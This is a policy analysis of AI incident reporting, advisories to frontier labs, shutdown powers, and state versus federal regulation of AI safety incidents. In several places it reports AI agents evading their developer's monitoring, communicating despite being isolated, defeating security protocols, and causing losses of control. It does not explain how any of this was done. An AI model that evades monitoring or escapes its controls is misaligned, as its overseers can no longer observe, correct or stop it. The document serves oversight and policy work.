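After reading this account, another laboratory could check whether its supposedly isolated agents can communicate, and it would know that closing one channel may not be enough.

The closest thing to an official warning came ten weeks later, on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The main author at NIST was its AI center, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was renamed because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

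The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice on "control incidents", in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. Under the practices, developers should let agents connect only to approved network addresses and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. They should plan how to shut agents down if monitoring fails, and check that monitoring, logging and shutdown controls work before restarting the agents.

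Developers should also keep the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Investigators could then test the model that caused the incident, even if the company had since retrained it.

These practices would have been useful to OpenAI before July, and other laboratories can use them now. But they are general guidance on handling incidents, not an alert about a newly discovered fault. They built on a May NIST workshop and a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, so the attack can't have been the only reason for them.

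No authority is known to have publicly alerted other laboratories to the specific weaknesses behind the July attack. It isn't clear whether Cal OES's cybersecurity center or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned any laboratories privately. Other laboratories appear to have learned about the weaknesses mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the researchers OpenAI allowed to investigate.

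That depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Competitors may have missed useful lessons from any losses of control it acknowledged only to California.

### What an advisory on the hypothetical report would need

The agency would first have to learn which software was at fault, because the developer didn't name it in its short report. It could then send every frontier developer an advisory like the one below. The version numbers and deadlines are invented.

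| Part | Outline |
|---|---|
| Affected systems | Versions 4.0 to 4.3 of the monitoring program, wherever a developer uses it to watch a frontier model, including an unreleased one |
| Hazard | A model can act without the program recording it. This has happened during ordinary internal work. |
| Action | Record the model's activity with a second program that the model can't reach. Until that program is running, cut off the model's access to the internet and other internal systems. Search old logs for unexplained gaps. Install the repaired version when it is available. |
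| Deadline | 72 hours for the second program, and seven days after release for the repaired version |
| Confirmation | Within ten days, tell the agency whether the company uses the program, what it has done and whether it found gaps in its logs |

The description of the hazard covers what developers need to look for but not how the model avoided monitoring. The temporary measures matter because the maker may need weeks to repair the software, and a developer could keep running the model in the meantime.

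The deadlines would only be requests, because the state laws set no penalty for missing them.

New York could probably go further on confirmation, since DIGIT could try to adopt a rule requiring developers to answer in writing when an advisory asks whether they use a faulty product. The rule wouldn't make them install the repair, but a company that falsely claimed to have installed it could owe a penalty for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. DIGIT would also learn how many developers were exposed and whether the same incident had happened elsewhere.

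The advisory might miss smaller companies, which could be running equally capable models with the same faulty software. Only large frontier developers have to give New York and Illinois a contact person, so the agencies would have to find the smaller ones themselves.

### Trade secrets, unfixed weaknesses and different designs

A developer might object that its choice of monitoring software is a trade secret. The agency could name the software without naming the company, but there are so few frontier developers that competitors might guess which one had the incident. The agency could make that harder by sending the same questions to every developer, including the one that filed the report. It would also have to leave out details that only that developer could have supplied.

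Warning people about an unfixed weakness is riskier because attackers read advisories too. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic showing that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". A description of how to avoid monitoring could also reach AI models through their training data or a web search.

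The agency could reduce this danger by telling the software's maker first, then the developers in private, and the public only after the flaw is fixed. Private reporting to a single company has worked. In 2025, NIST's AI center found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the center's staff could take over the agent's session about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI described the work after it and the center had worked together to fix such flaws.

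In that case the center had to contact only the company whose product it was testing. With shared software, an agency would have to trust several competitors to keep the warning private, and anyone it left out would remain exposed.

Unlike aircraft of the same type, frontier models from different companies don't share a design, so a fault in one company's model may not exist in another's. This is less of a problem for warnings when the fault lies in the software around the model. The FBI was able to warn people about ARTEX, which can run on models from several companies, because the alert concerned the tool.

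An advisory can also describe the circumstances in which a problem appears. The October practices focus on unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards, whoever made them. An agency could likewise ask every developer that tests such agents to check whether the agents can pass messages to one another.

An advisory about a model's tendency to deceive is harder to write, because there may be no faulty version to name and no fix to install. The agency could describe the task and the conditions under which the deception occurred, and ask other developers to run a similar test. A negative result would be only weak evidence that their models were safe, because a small difference in the test might change how a model behaves.

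### Proposals for sharing warnings

Published proposals deal mostly with getting information to governments. Narayan's plan for sharing reports between states would let more officials see a report, and they might recognize a shared hazard, but one of them would still have to write a warning and send it to developers.

The October practices call for developers to report control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI center and the NSA, and to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. These reports could reveal problems too minor for the state laws to cover, including some of the losses of control that OpenAI never described publicly. But reporting is voluntary, and The Vanguard USA's account mentions no commitment by the agencies to pass what they learn to other developers.

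CIRCIA is a stronger model because it requires CISA to send anonymized warnings when an incident report reveals a continuing threat. An AI version could require the regulator to decide within a few days whether other developers are exposed and, if so, to contact them. The European Commission could already alert providers through its requests for information.

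## The dispute over stronger powers at the end of 2026

By December 2026, state officials and members of Congress had proposed ways for governments to learn more about AI incidents and stop dangerous models. Critics mainly object that stronger powers would make companies less candid, duplicate work that attorneys general can already do, and add investigators who ask the same questions. Another dispute is whether the states or the federal government should hold these powers.

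### What Newsom and Hochul proposed

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, Governor Newsom cited AI agents that had worked alone and together to defeat companies' security protocols, and he asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law. One change would count loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Another would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which was also in a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

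Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

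UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, describes how a shutdown would work:

1. **Evidence.** Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control.
2. **Order.** They choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order takes effect immediately, but the developer can ask a court to block it.
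3. **Release.** Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
4. **Investigation.** Cal OES investigates, identifies lessons and updates its safety guidance.

Cal OES would gain an express duty to investigate, but only after a shutdown order. In the hypothetical case, the model evaded its developer's monitoring, which might count as a serious risk of losing control. But a two-sentence incident report is unlikely to be compelling evidence of that risk. The independent testers might supply such evidence, because they would have access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings.

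The proposals need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

New York Governor Hochul said in September that her government was considering kill switches that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control AI model, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported. When the state's registration portal opened in November, she described New York's approach as a national model, according to The Paypers.

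Shutdown powers had looked unlikely a few months earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis covering the period through June 2026, found that the kill switch had lost support and was missing from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

A more cautious view is that California should first make the existing law work. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. They warn that governments can lock in ineffective rules by acting too early and leave people exposed by waiting. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

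### Whether follow-up makes companies less candid

A company's incident report can become evidence against it. Suppose the hypothetical developer reports that a model avoided monitoring because nobody had read the monitoring alerts for a month. If the company's published framework promised daily checks, it has more or less admitted to breaking the law. American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and a corporation has no constitutional right to withhold documents because they might incriminate it. The state AI laws protect incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't stop an attorney general from using them.

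A careful lawyer would advise the developer to report as little as the law allows. If the agency could also compel answers, the lawyer might worry that each extra detail would lead to another demand for information. The developer might also decide that a borderline incident isn't reportable.

Supporters of stronger powers reply that companies already have a reason to be vague, because a vague report may end the matter if the agency can't compel answers. An agency with that power would probably respond to a vague report with questions, so the company would gain less by leaving things out. But the power helps only when a company files a report. To discover incidents that a company has decided not to report, the state still needs whistleblowers, auditors or victims who notice something wrong.

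Lawmakers can also limit how governments use a report while leaving them free to investigate the incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas dated 23 June, takes this approach. A developer would have seven days to send the Commerce Department a detailed report and would have to supplement the report as it learned more. The report would cover known vulnerabilities and failed safeguards, so the hypothetical developer would have to name the shared software if it knew about the fault.

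In return, nobody could use the report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Other limits on use offer different amounts of protection:

| | What the law prevents | What authorities can still use |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Release of the report under public-records laws | The report itself |
| CIRCIA | Penalties based solely on the report or on an answer to CISA's initial request | Ordinary business records, and information CISA had to subpoena |
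| AI Incident Reporting Act (draft) | Use of the report to regulate or penalize the developer | Independent evidence, and the report itself to prevent harm or enforce the reporting duty |
| NASA's aviation reporting program | FAA enforcement based on the report, except for accidents and crimes | Evidence from other sources |

Moran's draft keeps safety reporting fairly separate from punishment. The Commerce Department could use the hypothetical report to warn other developers about the shared software, but an attorney general couldn't present it in court as proof of a broken promise.

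The draft is less clear about evidence that investigators find because of the report. It allows a case based on information "obtained independently of the report". If an attorney general learned of the unread alerts from a report and then subpoenaed the logs, the developer would argue that the logs weren't obtained independently. Congress could prevent that dispute by specifying whether investigators may use a report to decide which records to demand.

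There is little direct evidence about how AI companies would respond to such powers. CIRCIA's subpoena rules had not taken effect by early December 2026, and the states' AI incident reports are confidential.

Aviation provides some indirect evidence. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report safety problems, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licenses. The next year NASA took over collecting the reports, and it removes identifying details from them. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations now bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year.

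NASA's experience is a good argument for protecting reports but a weaker one against follow-up powers. A pilot's identity is much easier to conceal than a frontier AI developer's. The FAA also kept its powers to act on dangerous defects and to require manufacturers to report them, so protected reports and compulsory powers can coexist.

### Whether attorneys general can do the job

Attorneys general have already done much of what supporters want a new agency to do. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's attorney general learned of more than 80 losses of control and asked a court to order changes to the company's testing. Neither used the frontier AI laws, so opponents of a new agency can argue that states should give attorneys general more staff instead.

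They are slow, however. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack became public. Some of that delay was necessary, because a prosecutor needs evidence that will hold up in court. But a regulator may need to stop a hazard before anyone can prove who was at fault.

An attorney general also usually needs to suspect a violation before investigating. A safety agency could ask which software failed and who else used it, even if the hypothetical developer had kept every promise.

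Priorities can change after an election too. In November 2026 Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Iowa and Texas both joined the August letter to OpenAI, so their new attorneys general will decide what those states do next. They may well continue, since attorneys general from both parties have investigated the company.

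A dedicated agency would still face some of these problems. Companies could challenge its subpoenas, governors could change its priorities, and it would have to compete for technical staff, as the EU's AI Office does. New York's ASSET Unit is meant to develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring, so its lawyers could recommend new powers if the existing ones prove inadequate. Cal OES has also gained some expertise from Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report and now works there.

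Still, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) observe in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither state's law provides a framework for analyzing incident reports. An attorney general can manage without one by looking for a violation. But an agency that can issue subpoenas and has no method for deciding which incidents are dangerous might collect thousands of pages of logs without knowing what to look for.

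Attorneys general are therefore well suited to punishing deception and broken promises, but are a poor substitute for an agency that can identify a shared fault and act on it within days.

### Duplicate reports and duplicate investigations

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that the states are creating overlapping systems for the same risks. In *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, Omaar cites the states' different reporting deadlines, New York's fees, and New York's requirement that large developers identify anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Omaar calls the extra work a "compliance tax" that takes money away from safety research.

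She also argues that either California's deadline is inadequate or New York's shorter one is unnecessary. In her view, each state is writing a provisional judgment into law instead of improving a national one.

Phillips-Robins and Singer reply that the two laws are more alike than different, because New York copied much of California's text. They argue that the many conflicting frontier AI rules that some feared have not appeared. CSIS argues that states are testing approaches that Congress can later adopt.

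California's latest recommendations partly resolve Omaar's dilemma, because they show that the state can revise its first choice of deadline. Newsom's advisers now favor 48 hours. But if the Legislature adopts that deadline and the other states keep 72 hours, the states' deadlines will still differ.

The duplication adds fairly little work when companies only have to file initial reports. The three laws require the same four items, so a developer could write one report and send it to every state by the earliest deadline. Large companies can probably handle the extra filings, and smaller ones face no civil penalties for missing them.

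Investigations take up more of a company's time. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was dealing with inquiries from Alabama, California, the US Senate, the FTC and the European Commission. Investigators may want the same logs in different formats and on different dates, and the engineers who understand those logs may also be repairing the fault.

But a second investigator can catch what the first one missed. If Cal OES had been the only authority able to ask questions, its view that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable might have ended the matter, and California might not have learned of the other losses of control.

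Governments can reduce the duplication without choosing a single investigator. Under CIRCIA, a company does not have to report to CISA if it must give substantially similar information to another federal agency and that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. State authorities could agree to accept one another's reports and coordinate their demands for documents. They would need secure systems and clear rules about who could use the material in court.

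Industry groups often estimate a much higher cost for state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of the savings would come from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so legislators can learn almost nothing from it about the cost of following up incidents at a few frontier developers.

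### How a federal rule could replace state incident reports

The three state laws anticipate one solution to duplicate reporting. Officials can designate a federal standard and let developers follow it instead of the state's own rules. In California, the process works like this:

1. Cal OES finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's, and designates it by regulation.
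2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer satisfies California's incident-reporting rules by meeting that standard. If it fails to meet it, it violates the California law.

The federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so Cal OES would know that a developer had chosen the federal route but might not see its incident reports. Large developers would still have to send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, and members of the public could report incidents.

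Illinois has the same gap, while New York closes most of it by requiring copies of the federal reports.

The states' enforcement powers would be of limited use without those copies. California's attorney general could sue a large developer for failing to meet the federal standard, but would first have to learn of the failure. New York's approach is a good model for a state that wants to accept federal reports and still keep track of incidents.

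These clauses had little practical effect at the end of 2026, because no federal law required frontier developers to report incidents. California's clause also covers guidance, so Cal OES could consider designating the voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October, but it would first have to decide that they were at least equivalent to the state's reporting rules. If it designated them, a developer that chose to follow them would be legally required to do so in California.

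### The executive order and the White House Accord

President Trump wants to limit state AI laws, but he can't repeal them by executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order created a Justice Department task force to bring those challenges and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money.

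The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the commission probably lacks the authority to do that. They note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation that would override state AI laws.

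The administration has preferred voluntary commitments from the companies. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

The Accord is legally unenforceable, so it can't give an agency the power to demand incident records. Newsom has said that Trump's reliance on companies to regulate themselves allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". The Accord could still help an attorney general if a company falsely told the public that it was keeping the Accord's promises, because that statement might violate consumer-protection law.

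### The bills in Congress

Three congressional proposals would, in different ways, give a federal agency powers that neither the executive order nor the Accord provides. They are Moran's draft; the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu of California; and the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (draft) | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
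|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | A new Commerce Department official for AI security |
| Express investigative powers | Inspect records and subpoena documents or testimony | None in Broadband Breakfast's account | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Orders after an incident | Correct a reporting violation | Slow or shut down an AI system | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
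| Highest stated civil penalty | $2 million per day | $20 million per day | $10 million per violation per day |

Moran's draft would do the most to improve a vague report. It would let the Commerce Department subpoena material relevant to whether a developer had complied with the reporting law. Since a report must include known vulnerabilities, investigators could demand the name of the faulty software. They could also order the developer to hand over records it had left out. The department could require corrective action, but only to enforce the reporting law, so it probably couldn't order changes to the model.

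The Kill Switch Act provides for a stronger order but might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The act covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover more incidents. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is killed or injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under it.

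Its emergency powers also have limits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The secretary of commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a prompt hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

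The FRONTIER Act's effect on the states is more controversial. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting and independent audits. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

However, the bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive federal incident reports and sue over violations. California's attorney general could then get reports without waiting for Cal OES to pass them on. The bill would also preserve generally applicable state laws, so cases under consumer-protection or nuisance law could continue. It is less clear whether a state could still adopt Newsom's proposed shutdown power. The summary doesn't list emergency orders among the areas where states would lose authority, but a developer could argue that a state order conflicted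 with the federal system.

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for leaving out whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Employees could report incidents through the federal system, but the bill itself wouldn't protect their jobs.

On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal law and overriding only weaker ones. She had not released new bill text by late November. Her proposal would let California require reports within 48 hours even if Congress chose a longer deadline. Developers would still face different rules in different states, which the industry wants to avoid.

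The two sides argued over this at a conference on 1 December. Utah Representative Doug Fiefia said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a proposal to ban state rules for three years (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, wanted a single national standard for companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

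Lieu hopes Congress will pass the Kill Switch Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Trump can veto legislation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier AI rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

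### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules for the largest developers. CSIS says these rules could apply at the state, federal or international level.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower AI development. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators with that access might notice an incident that a company had missed or described badly. But a voluntary arrangement wouldn't necessarily let them give regulators the company's logs.

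These commitments don't show whether the companies would accept a power to subpoena records after an incident or to shut down a model. The companies may support national rules partly because one federal law would replace several state ones. OpenAI's dispute with California over the attorney general's subpoenas also shows that a company can support regulation in general and still dispute a particular demand.
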